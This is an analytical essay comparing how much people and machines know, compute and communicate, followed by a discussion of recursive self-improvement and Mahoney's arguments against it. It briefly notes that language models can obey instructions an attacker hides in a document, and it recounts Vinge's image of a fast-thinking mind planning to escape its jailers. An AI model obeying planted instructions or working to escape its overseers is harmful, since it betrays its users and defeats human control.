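Landauer used how well people recognise pictures to estimate how much information they store about each one. According to Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Landauer assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random code. If the codes were short, a new picture would often match the code of an old one, and people would often claim to recognise pictures they had never seen. If someone has studied 1,000 pictures and mistakes one new picture in ten for an old one, there must be about 10,000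 possible codes, so each code needs 13.3 bits. Landauer's range was 10 to 14 bits per item, and a later large experiment by Brady and colleagues gave 13.8.

How many bits a memory takes depends on what the person already knows. Landauer allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of a word. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that a word takes 43 bits for a learner who knows only how common each sound is, but 16 for one who also knows which sounds tend to follow which.

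Landauer's figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. Other methods give higher figures. Wolff (2018), in *The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge*, based an estimate on the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He assumed that the everyday knowledge missing from the encyclopaedia is roughly equal in size to the part of its contents that a person does not know. The encyclopaedia is about 1,300 megabytes when compressed, ten times Landauer's figure, but nobody has tested the assumption.

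Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used language models to estimate how much the cortex stores. He guessed that about a tenth of it holds the kind of information a language model also holds, and that this takes about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then store about 10 gigabytes, equivalent to learning 100 bits every second for 25 years. He later raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text might take up 3 gigabytes. Peek's memory is better evidence of the brain's capacity than of how much most people know.

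### What synapses could store

Estimates from anatomy are far higher. Experience changes the strength of synapses, so the brain can store information in those strengths. A synapse can store more information if it can reliably take more distinct strengths.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated that number from electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. Occasionally the output fibre of one neuron makes two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses have the same history of signals, so a perfectly precise brain would make them the same size. Because a synapse's size is closely related to its strength, any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

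The team found 20 such pairs, and the typical variation within a pair was about 8% of the pair's average size. Across all the synapses, size varied by a factor of 60. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

Sharma misreports this result as 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse, which would be only 2.2 bits. The error makes little difference to the estimate for the whole brain. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could store 59 terabytes and 10¹⁵ synapses could store 590 terabytes. Sharma's 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, is the top of that range rounded up.

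A brain may not be able to use all this capacity. Synapses are unreliable, and many spikes arrive without releasing any chemical signal. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse would have to average its input over anything from a few seconds to more than 20 minutes to achieve the precision they found. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an observer who could inspect every synapse directly could read out the theoretical maximum, but a network of neurons has to retrieve its memories through its own spikes.

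### Why the brain has so much spare capacity

By Mahoney's figures, a brain learns 10⁹ bits and has 10¹⁵ synapses, or a million synapses per bit. Landauer had noticed the same mismatch and speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more capacity than storage requires.

Byrnes assumes fewer synapses and more learning, which still leaves a thousand synapses per bit. He suggests several reasons. Synapses calculate as well as store, so a piece of information that contributes to a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the field of view. Learning may also require the brain to track a huge number of possible beliefs, nearly all false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. If Byrnes is right, most of a brain's capacity is working space and should not be counted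 as knowledge.

Mahoney also put the brain's genetic information at 10⁷ bits. If genes supply only a hundredth as much information as a person learns, they can specify how a brain learns but not most of what it comes to know. Mahoney used the gap to argue that people can understand their own code, since they can learn far more than it contains. He did not explain where 10⁷ bits came from. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, so his argument works only if most of the genome is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain.

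### All the world's data

The usual figure for the world's data in 2024 is about 2 × 10²³ bytes. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) reports that the world generated 6.9 petabytes (6.9 × 10¹⁵ bytes) every second in 2025, or about 2.2 × 10²³ bytes over the year. The figure comes from IDC, the market-research firm Larini runs, which forecasts 17.1 petabytes per second in 2029.

The table compares the 2025 figure with what 8.2 billion people hold on each estimate.

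| Basis of the estimate | Per person | All people (bytes) | 2025 data divided by human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests | 125 MB | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 210,000 |
| Comparison with an encyclopaedia | 1.3 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 20,000 |
| Upper limit allowing for exceptional memories | 100 GB | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 270 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 59 TB | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.45 |
| Storage of 10¹⁵ bytes per brain | 1,000 TB | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.03 |

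If all data counts as machine knowledge and only what people have learned counts as human knowledge, machines passed humans long ago. On Landauer's estimate, a million one-terabyte disks could hold everything that everyone alive has learned. Machines have not yet passed the total that human brains could store. On IDC's forecast, the data created each year will exceed the lower estimate of that capacity by 2029. If it then kept doubling about every three years, it would pass the higher estimate in about 2041.

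However, IDC (2025) counts the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume each year, rather than the data machines hold. Much of this data, such as an unrecorded video call, soon disappears. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029* covers storage separately, including the capacity of the world's devices and how much data they hold. To match the capacity of human brains, those devices would need 59 to 1,000 terabytes for every person alive. Even the data generated in 2025 came to only 27 terabytes per person, so machine storage will probably exceed the capacity of brains later than the dates above.

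On Landauer's estimate, the machine total is so far ahead that the difference between generating data and keeping it matters much less. Larini reports that only a tenth of the data is original content, but even that tenth is about 20,000 times everything people have learned. Calling this data knowledge is harder to justify. A camera that films an empty car park all night produces original data, but nobody learns anything from it. AI models are a better comparison because they use what they have learned to answer questions and carry out tasks, while most recordings are only stored.

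### How much an AI model can learn

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Measuring how much the parameters hold requires knowing exactly how much information the training data contains, so researchers use invented facts or random strings.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, puts the information about each person at about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model with 23.8 million parameters that memorised a million such people would therefore hold 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found about the same amount when the models saw each fact 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, they found about 1 bit per parameter, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues report in *How Much Information Can We Fit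 inside a Transformer?* (2026).

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They counted a string as memorised to the extent that it could be written in fewer bits with the model than without it. They used larger and larger sets of strings until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so models, like brains, learn much less than their storage could hold.

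The measured number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in small models that had to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 2 × 10¹² to 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. By Landauer's estimate, that is as much as 2,000 to 3,600 people have learned, but it is only as much as two to five people hold if each is at Byrnes's upper limit. These figures are valid only if capacity keeps growing in proportion to size well beyond the models Morris's team trained, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters.

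Basareh and colleagues dispute that assumption. They searched for the smallest model that could perfectly memorise a given number of random facts, tuning the training carefully and repeating each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word or name. They argue that earlier researchers found slower growth because those researchers trained their models too briefly and did too little tuning.

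But their largest test had only 49,920 facts, and the models also needed a table that held a separate list of numbers for every name and grew with the number of facts. In any case, a parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, so a trillion of them can hold at most 2 terabytes, less than five times the figure based on Morris's experiments.

### Copies and overlap

Companies run many copies of the same model. If we simply add up what each copy holds, at 3.6 bits per parameter, a million copies of a trillion-parameter model hold 3.6 × 10¹⁸ bits. That is almost half of the 8.2 × 10¹⁸ bits that people have learned, by Landauer's estimate, and 2.3 million copies would exceed it.

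But the extra copies contain nothing new. Anyone who has one copy can produce the rest by following the instruction "repeat this a million times", and the number itself takes only about 20 bits to write. In information theory, *H* stands for the amount of information, and the total for two models is

*H*(*A*, *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B* | *A*),

where the last term is what *B* adds for someone who already has *A*. For an exact copy it is zero, so a million copies hold the same 3.6 × 10¹² bits of distinct knowledge as one. They can do a million times as much computation, which is why copies count towards the computation crossing but not towards a crossing in distinct knowledge.

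Copies stop being identical when their owners train them further. Owners can do this with little computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small added set, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store at least 2 bits per added parameter. If a million companies each trained an adapter of 10 million parameters on their own records, the adapters could together hold about 2 × 10¹³ bits, more than five times as much as the trillion-parameter model they share.

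Human knowledge also overlaps. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, nearly all of them about the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms. For a billion speakers, that adds up to 1.25 × 10¹⁶ bits, but because they mostly know the same words, the total without duplicates is not much more than 12.5 million. Knowledge of the language is only about 1% of the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimates each person remembers. People also share school lessons, songs and news, but much of what they remember about their own families, homes and jobs is known to few others.

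Nobody has measured how much of a person's knowledge is unique. A trillion-parameter model holds 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or about 440 bits for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If people know on average more than 440 bits that nobody else knows, humanity has more distinct knowledge than the model. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person learns that much in less than four minutes. If 1% of what each person knows is unique, it would take about 23,000 such models, with no overlap between them, to match humanity.

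Hardware is not the main obstacle to closing this gap. Based on Landauer's estimate, storing everything people have learned would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ parameters, counting shared knowledge separately for each person. At 16 bits each, these parameters would need less than three times the fast memory of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Finding enough for the models to learn would be harder. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. That text contains at most 5.6 × 10¹³ bits, so no model can learn more than that from it. People have learned about 150,000 times as much, so even many times more text would not be enough. Developers would also have to train models on recordings and sensor readings.

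A model with a search tool can also use documents it has not memorised. People can search the same documents, so it would be odd to count them only as machine knowledge. Doing so would put machines far ahead again.

### Tacit and local knowledge

Much of what people know is not in any document. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, people can recognise a familiar face in a crowd but cannot explain how.

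In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on people's knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-full. No central office could collect all such knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and goes out of date quickly.

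Landauer's estimate may be too low because his tests missed tacit knowledge, including physical skills and probably much of people's practical judgement. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, people would hold about 10²¹ bytes, which is still only about 5% of the original content generated in 2025. But their lead over AI models would be a thousand times larger.

The value of local knowledge has little to do with its size. The news that a bridge has closed takes only a few bits, but it can save a driver hours. In a total measured in bits, that news counts the same as an equally small piece of car-park footage. Machines could therefore hold far more information than people and still lack the facts needed for a particular decision.

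The reply to both objections is that machines now record much of what used to exist only in people's heads. Ships transmit their positions, warehouses scan their stock, and phones track traffic. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can keep logs of what they tried and whether it worked. Larini expects a billion agents to make the volume of data grow even faster.

The reply works better against Polanyi than against Hayek. A program that can learn a skill from examples does not need anyone to explain it. Developers have trained programs to recognise faces from photographs, although nobody can fully describe what those programs have learned. In that sense, machines can have tacit knowledge too. Learning a physical skill takes more than video, because a film of a cyclist does not show the forces the rider feels. Sensors on the bicycle could record some of those forces.

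Local knowledge is harder to capture because some of it leaves no record. A shop's sales records show what customers bought, but not which out-of-stock items they would have bought or why the manager distrusts a supplier. People may also withhold what they know, as Hayek's shipper would if competitors asked where the empty ships were. Companies have the same reason to keep their sensor data and agents' logs private. A fact in one company's logs adds to the world's total, but other companies' machines cannot use it.

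## Whether larger totals mean greater ability

Computing power is as scattered as knowledge, and a laboratory that runs short of it can't use the chips in people's games consoles. Yet the forecast assumes that larger totals bring greater ability. Machines could have more total computing power than human brains and still be less able than people, or become more able than people while their total is still smaller.

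### Hardware without software

Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware, but he also described a future in which the software never arrives. Engineers would have very powerful machines and digital signal processing so good that its results looked analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up".

Something like the long wait that Vinge expected has happened. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, became the first machine to run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. If he was right, hardware equal to one brain has existed for 18 years. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, supercomputers have still been fast enough for about eight years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, indicates that the software has not caught up. It describes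 a fairly broad consensus that present methods need more ingredients before a system can match a typical person on most mental tasks.

Part of the delay arises because running a mind takes much less computation than finding out how to build one. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, so Roadrunner would have needed 20 years to give one artificial mind a human upbringing. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, running at a third of its rated speed, can do that much computing in about 13 hours. Researchers with such a cluster can try hundreds of designs and discard the failures. More hardware can therefore help researchers develop the software sooner, but nobody can calculate how much sooner from a hardware total.

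To illustrate the difference that software makes, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same point in 2016, arguing that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

Speed matters much more to a mind that is already capable. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers. Each day for the jailers gives the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. He called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in some way that speed alone cannot produce. The dog example also assumes that the software stays the same, but programmers can use a faster computer to look for better software.

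### What grows when computation speeds up

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked what would grow if computation sped up without limit. He imagined software minds ("insiders") living in a simulated world and biological people ("outsiders") watching them.

Suppose the computers running the simulation become a thousand times faster, and everything in the simulation speeds up equally. An insider's thoughts are faster, but so are her clock and her colleagues, so she notices no change. If she has a window onto the real world, she sees it slow down, with one real hour lasting almost six weeks of her time. To outsiders, life in the simulation becomes too fast to follow. They can record it and play it back slowly, but one real day's recording takes nearly three years to watch. Eventually their equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical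 properties.

Hutter thought the outsiders might then stop recognising what they saw as intelligence. A society that runs on information has good reasons to compress it, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. From outside, the most advanced society imaginable might therefore look like an odd physical process. Meanwhile, the insiders have the same thoughts and make the same decisions as before, only sooner, so neither group has seen an intelligence explosion even though computation has exploded.

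The result changes if the extra computing power goes to something else.

| Use of the extra computing | What insiders observe | What outsiders observe |
|---|---|---|
| The whole simulated world runs faster | No change, except that the real world slows down | Events too fast to follow, and eventually noise |
| More insiders, at the same speed | A larger society in which no individual is more intelligent | Possibly more inventions per year |
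| Insiders run faster but their surroundings do not | More time to think about each event | Better decisions, up to a point |

A larger society might be more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. Hutter doubted that intelligence keeps increasing with size without limit, and saw no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

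Real AI systems are closest to the last row, because the world they deal with does not speed up when they do. If a drug-design program runs a thousand times faster, it can do a thousand times as much computation between laboratory results, but the cells grow no faster. Once the program has extracted all it can from the latest result, more computation is of little use until the next one arrives.

Some tasks also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a faster computer cannot improve on a player who never loses. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no machine can complete the search for it. Hutter extended this idea to intelligence in general, using a measure that he and Shane Legg had defined. It averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and an ideal agent called AIXI, which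 no real computer can run, has the highest score.

Intelligence cannot grow for ever on that scale, but rescaling the score can make it appear to. If *I* is the score, then 1/(1 − *I*) is 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. Hutter considered the original scale more plausible because going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small improvement, though a small advantage might still decide which of two rivals wins. He doubted that people are already near the top of the scale, but could not rule it out.

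Hutter accepted that many programs make better decisions when given more computation, provided they use it well. But the gains are often much smaller than the increase in computing. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 1,200 times as much computation to look one more move ahead for each side. As Genewein and colleagues point out, chess programs and other search programs became strong mainly by learning which possibilities to ignore.

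Language models also improve with computation, and more predictably. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls roughly in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by 29%. A modest fall in loss can bring large gains on particular tasks, so this relationship is the best evidence that larger quantities produce greater ability. But *C* includes only the computation in one training run, not the work that chips do elsewhere.

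### Greater ability with a smaller total

Machines have often beaten people at particular tasks long before their total computation came near humanity's. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, though neither could do anything else. Deep Blue's success required one well-designed machine, and would have been just as possible with half as many other computers in the world.

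The systems of 2026 are much more general. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include:

- a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid;
- hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step;
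- the translation of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks;
- nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a user unauthorised privileges, with a draft repair for each.

Several of these claims come from the companies that built the systems, and others are only candidate results. A proof that passes Lean's checks is more secure than one checked only by its producers, as long as it proves the intended statement. Few individual experts could match even one of these feats in the same time. Yet all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had about half a percent of the combined computing power of all human brains, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

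The same systems fail at things people find ordinary. Genewein and colleagues report that models still have trouble learning continually from experience, working with very long contexts, planning reliably, and making sound decisions in situations that change in response to their actions. Someone who joins an office learns in a few weeks whom to ask about what, and still knows it a year later. A model with fixed parameters keeps such lessons only if someone stores them in notes or trains it again. Models also state falsehoods confidently and can obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

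More of the same computation may not fix these weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus, which people needed centuries of observation to develop. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, but if the argument is right, some abilities depend on physical experiments, which extra chips speed up only a little.

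One good system can surpass human experts in a given field while the total computation of machines is still far smaller than that of human brains. Exceeding the human total also does not guarantee superhuman ability in that field, because the extra machines may lack the right software or be doing something else.

Better software can also raise ability without adding to the total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. They combine this with hardware that gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and spending that grows 2.5-fold. Together the three factors give

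1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. By this measure, which they call effective compute, a single year gives developers the equivalent of ten times as much hardware, although the operations that the chips can perform grow only about fourfold. After five years at the same rates, a chip that nobody had replaced could do work that would have taken 243 such chips at the start (3⁵ = 243). A count of operations leaves out all of that improvement.

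### How the parts communicate

The human total adds up brains that cannot pool their thoughts. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) compared how much people and machines compute with how much they can communicate. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, defined an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth.

Lawrence estimated that people communicate by talking or reading at up to 60 bits per second, which he rounded to 100. He put their computing power at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on an estimate of what simulating a whole brain would take. Dividing computing power by communication rate gives a ratio of 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of the time ran at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and could send 10⁹ bits per second, so its ratio was only 10. Lawrence compared people to Formula 1 cars fitted with bicycle tyres, because they can share only a minute fraction of what their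 brains compute.

His figure for the brain is high, but lowering it a thousandfold, to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, still gives a human factor of 10¹³. An H100 is rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and can exchange about 7 × 10¹² bits per second with other chips in the same server. Its factor is therefore less than 300, and the human factor is more than thirty billion times as large.

If a person has learned 10⁹ bits, as Landauer estimated, saying it all at 60 bits per second would take over six months of nonstop talking, and the listener would retain only about two bits out of every 60. A computer can send the same amount over Lawrence's connection in one second without losing any of it. Copies of the same AI model can also share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters, whereas people have to teach one another.

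Limited bandwidth affects how people organise themselves. If the head of a company with 10,000 employees spent one minute talking to each, the conversations would take four working weeks. Companies therefore have managers who pass on summaries that leave out detail. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI in charge of a large organisation could talk to every member directly, so it would need fewer layers of management.

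Faster communication does not guarantee good judgement. A group benefits from members who know different things, and a million copies of one model may all miss the same things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much such a group would gain from working together. Errors can also spread quickly among machines that accept one another's output without checking it.

Lawrence thought that slow communication had also given people something valuable, because those who cannot send their thoughts directly have to build detailed models of one another. In his example, someone comes home to find their partner sitting in silence and realises that the partner's mother, who had been seriously ill, has died. Without a word, the person starts making the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner understands that the other person already knows. The sound itself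 carries almost no information, but the partner can interpret it because each of them can predict the other's thoughts. In later work, which Genewein and colleagues cite, Lawrence argues that machines with fast connections may never need to form such models. Language models may have picked up some of this skill from human writing, but nobody knows whether they have picked up enough.

### Comparison with a large organisation

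Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, define superintelligence by comparing one system with a large human organisation, rather than by using world totals. The system may consist of millions of copies working together. To qualify, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, on virtually any task. It should also be at least about ten times faster.

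The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

We can convert this standard into brain-equivalents. Suppose there are 50,000 experts, who together do 500,000 years' work in a decade. To do the same work in one year, a system with software exactly as efficient as a brain would need 500,000 brain-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, that is 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or just over 1% of the rated speed of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The computation of all living human brains is about 16,000 times that.

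On the middle estimate of the brain's computation, a superintelligence of this kind could exist long before total machine computation exceeds that of human brains. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, it would need only slightly more computing power than that of all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025. The missing parts are software that can do an expert's work in every field and a way to coordinate the copies. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone has already built one human-level system and that its copies can cooperate well.

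### Tokens and spoken words

Words are closer to thought than arithmetic operations are, so we could compare the tokens that AI services process with the words that people speak. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), a post about its May developer conference, the company's products process over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10¹⁵) tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. The 2026 figure is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens a day, or the equivalent of 8 × 10¹³ English words, since a token averages about three-quarters of a word.

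In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings of several hundred university students that each spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, 8.2 billion people would speak about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ words a day. The real number is probably lower, because students may talk more than average and babies hardly talk at all. Google alone was therefore processing at least 60% as many words as everyone in the world was speaking.

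It may have caught up since then. In May, outside developers' software was sending about 19 billion tokens a minute through Google's APIs, which let other programs use its models. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported about 22 billion in July, and ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reported 32 billion in late October, four times the rate of a year earlier. If traffic across all of Google's products grew in proportion, it reached about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ words a day, roughly as many as humans speak. But API traffic in May was equivalent to only a quarter of the total, and the rest may have grown more slowly. Including other companies' services would raise the machine figure.

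The comparison favors machines because processed tokens include the text that models read as well as the text they write. To count people the same way, we would have to add everything they hear and read. If a tenth of the tokens were output, Google's models wrote only about 6% as many words in May as people spoke. Agents also read the same text repeatedly. An agent that reads a 50,000-token file at each of 20 steps can add a million tokens to the count, even though the file contains only 50,000.

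Some tokens represent pieces of images or sound, so converting them all to words is only approximate. Counting only speech leaves out people's writing, silent thought and the mental work of seeing and moving. A word count also doesn't measure quality. A thousand nearly identical summaries of one news story count a thousand times as much as one, and a correct proof counts no more than a wrong one of the same length.

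The number of words is also a poor measure of computation. A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If Google's models used 100 billion parameters on average, processing the May total would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to 250,000 brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At that rate, a brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for every word a person speaks, about 20,000 times as many as the model performs per word, though most of the brain's operations are unrelated to speech. Machines could therefore process more words than humanity speaks while doing a tiny fraction of the computation in human brains.

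## Recursive self-improvement, and whether the crossing needs it

Some of the tokens that AI services process are used to build the next AI. Anthropic, which develops Claude, claimed in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If machine computation grows only because of help like this, then the crossing depends on recursive self-improvement. But people disagree about whether such help counts as recursive self-improvement.

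### Two meanings of one term

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means some feedback from AI to the research that improves AI, but they differ over how strong the feedback must be. Two economists compared the definitions in a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for AI that carries out the whole process without people.

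Suppose a model lets programmers finish the next model 20% sooner, and no later model helps them more than that. This is recursive self-improvement under the loose definition, but under the strict ones the programmers only have a better tool. People who agree about everything that happens in a laboratory can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term for this reason. They ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems can make AI progress speed up without growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because progress would still slow down if each discovery were sufficiently harder than the last.

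Some improvements are too brief to count as recursive self-improvement under any definition. A model that thinks longer about a question may answer it better, but the model is unchanged when the next question arrives. Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026) therefore requires that the change persist and that the changed system take part in the next round of improvement.

### Whether a program can write a better program

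The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin as soon as programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement (quoted in Yampolskiy 2015). Mahoney's list of June 2008 included two arguments that programs could never have this capacity.

Mahoney wrote that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The intuition is that running the parent program produces the child, so the child cannot contain anything that was not already in the parent.

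Peter de Blanc found a counterexample to Mahoney's rule. He imagined a machine that outputs a copy of itself, except that it adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. This produces infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many programs fit into any given number of bits, so some descendant must need more bits than the first machine. The parent of the earliest such descendant needs no more bits than the first machine, yet it produces a machine that needs more.

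The gain in this example is tiny, however. Thomas McCabe, in his reply to de Blanc, cited a theorem that limits it:

complexity of the output ≤ complexity of the program + complexity of the input + a small constant.

A description of the first machine and the number 1,000,000 are enough to describe the millionth machine. The number takes about 20 bits, which a person learns in ten seconds at the rate Landauer measured.

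McCabe thought the issue was irrelevant, because algorithmic complexity is not what people want from a machine. A billion PCs are only slightly more complex than one PC in this sense, but they can do far more work. The measure also ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, because it only has to try every possible continuation to the end of the game, but nobody could wait long enough to see its first move. A program that played almost as well but chose each move in one second would be an enormous improvement, even if it were no more complex.

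He added that any device connected to the real world receives hugely complex input. The theorem allows the output to be as complex as the program and its input combined, so a program that reads trillions of words, or runs experiments and records the results, can produce successors far more complex than itself.

Mahoney later worked out a formal model, which Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. A program has that goal if more running time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. One program improves on another with the same goal if, roughly, it scores higher in the same time. Every program prints another program when given the input −1. A program is recursively self-improving if it prints a better one, which prints a better one still, and so on for ever.

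A program that meets this definition is easy to write. Let the goal be to print a large number, and let program number *n* print *t* + *n* when it has *t* seconds. On the input −1, it prints program number *n* + 1. Each program beats the one before it, and the sequence never ends, but the programs only count, like de Blanc's machine, and learn nothing. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program in any such sequence grows no faster than log *n*, and Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

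That conclusion follows only for programs that have no contact with the outside world. In a September 2008 message that Denis quotes, Mahoney accepted that his definitions did not distinguish a self-improving program from any program that does better with more time. He then suggested defining recursive self-improvement as improvement without outside information, which excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. AI companies train their models on data and test their ideas by experiment, so a limit on isolated programs does not apply to what they are trying to do.

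### Whether it can recognise a better one

Mahoney also argued that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives a version of this argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. The rewriting is then a step in the original program's method of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. The proof works only if "can solve" means "could solve eventually, by any means", a definition under which anyone able to learn Japanese can already speak it.

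Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Mahoney considered tests of this kind in a message he wrote five days after his list. He imagined an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser dying. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but once the agents had solved chess, they could improve no further.

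Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid that ceiling, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds shows only that it is slightly more intelligent than they are. Mahoney also thought that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

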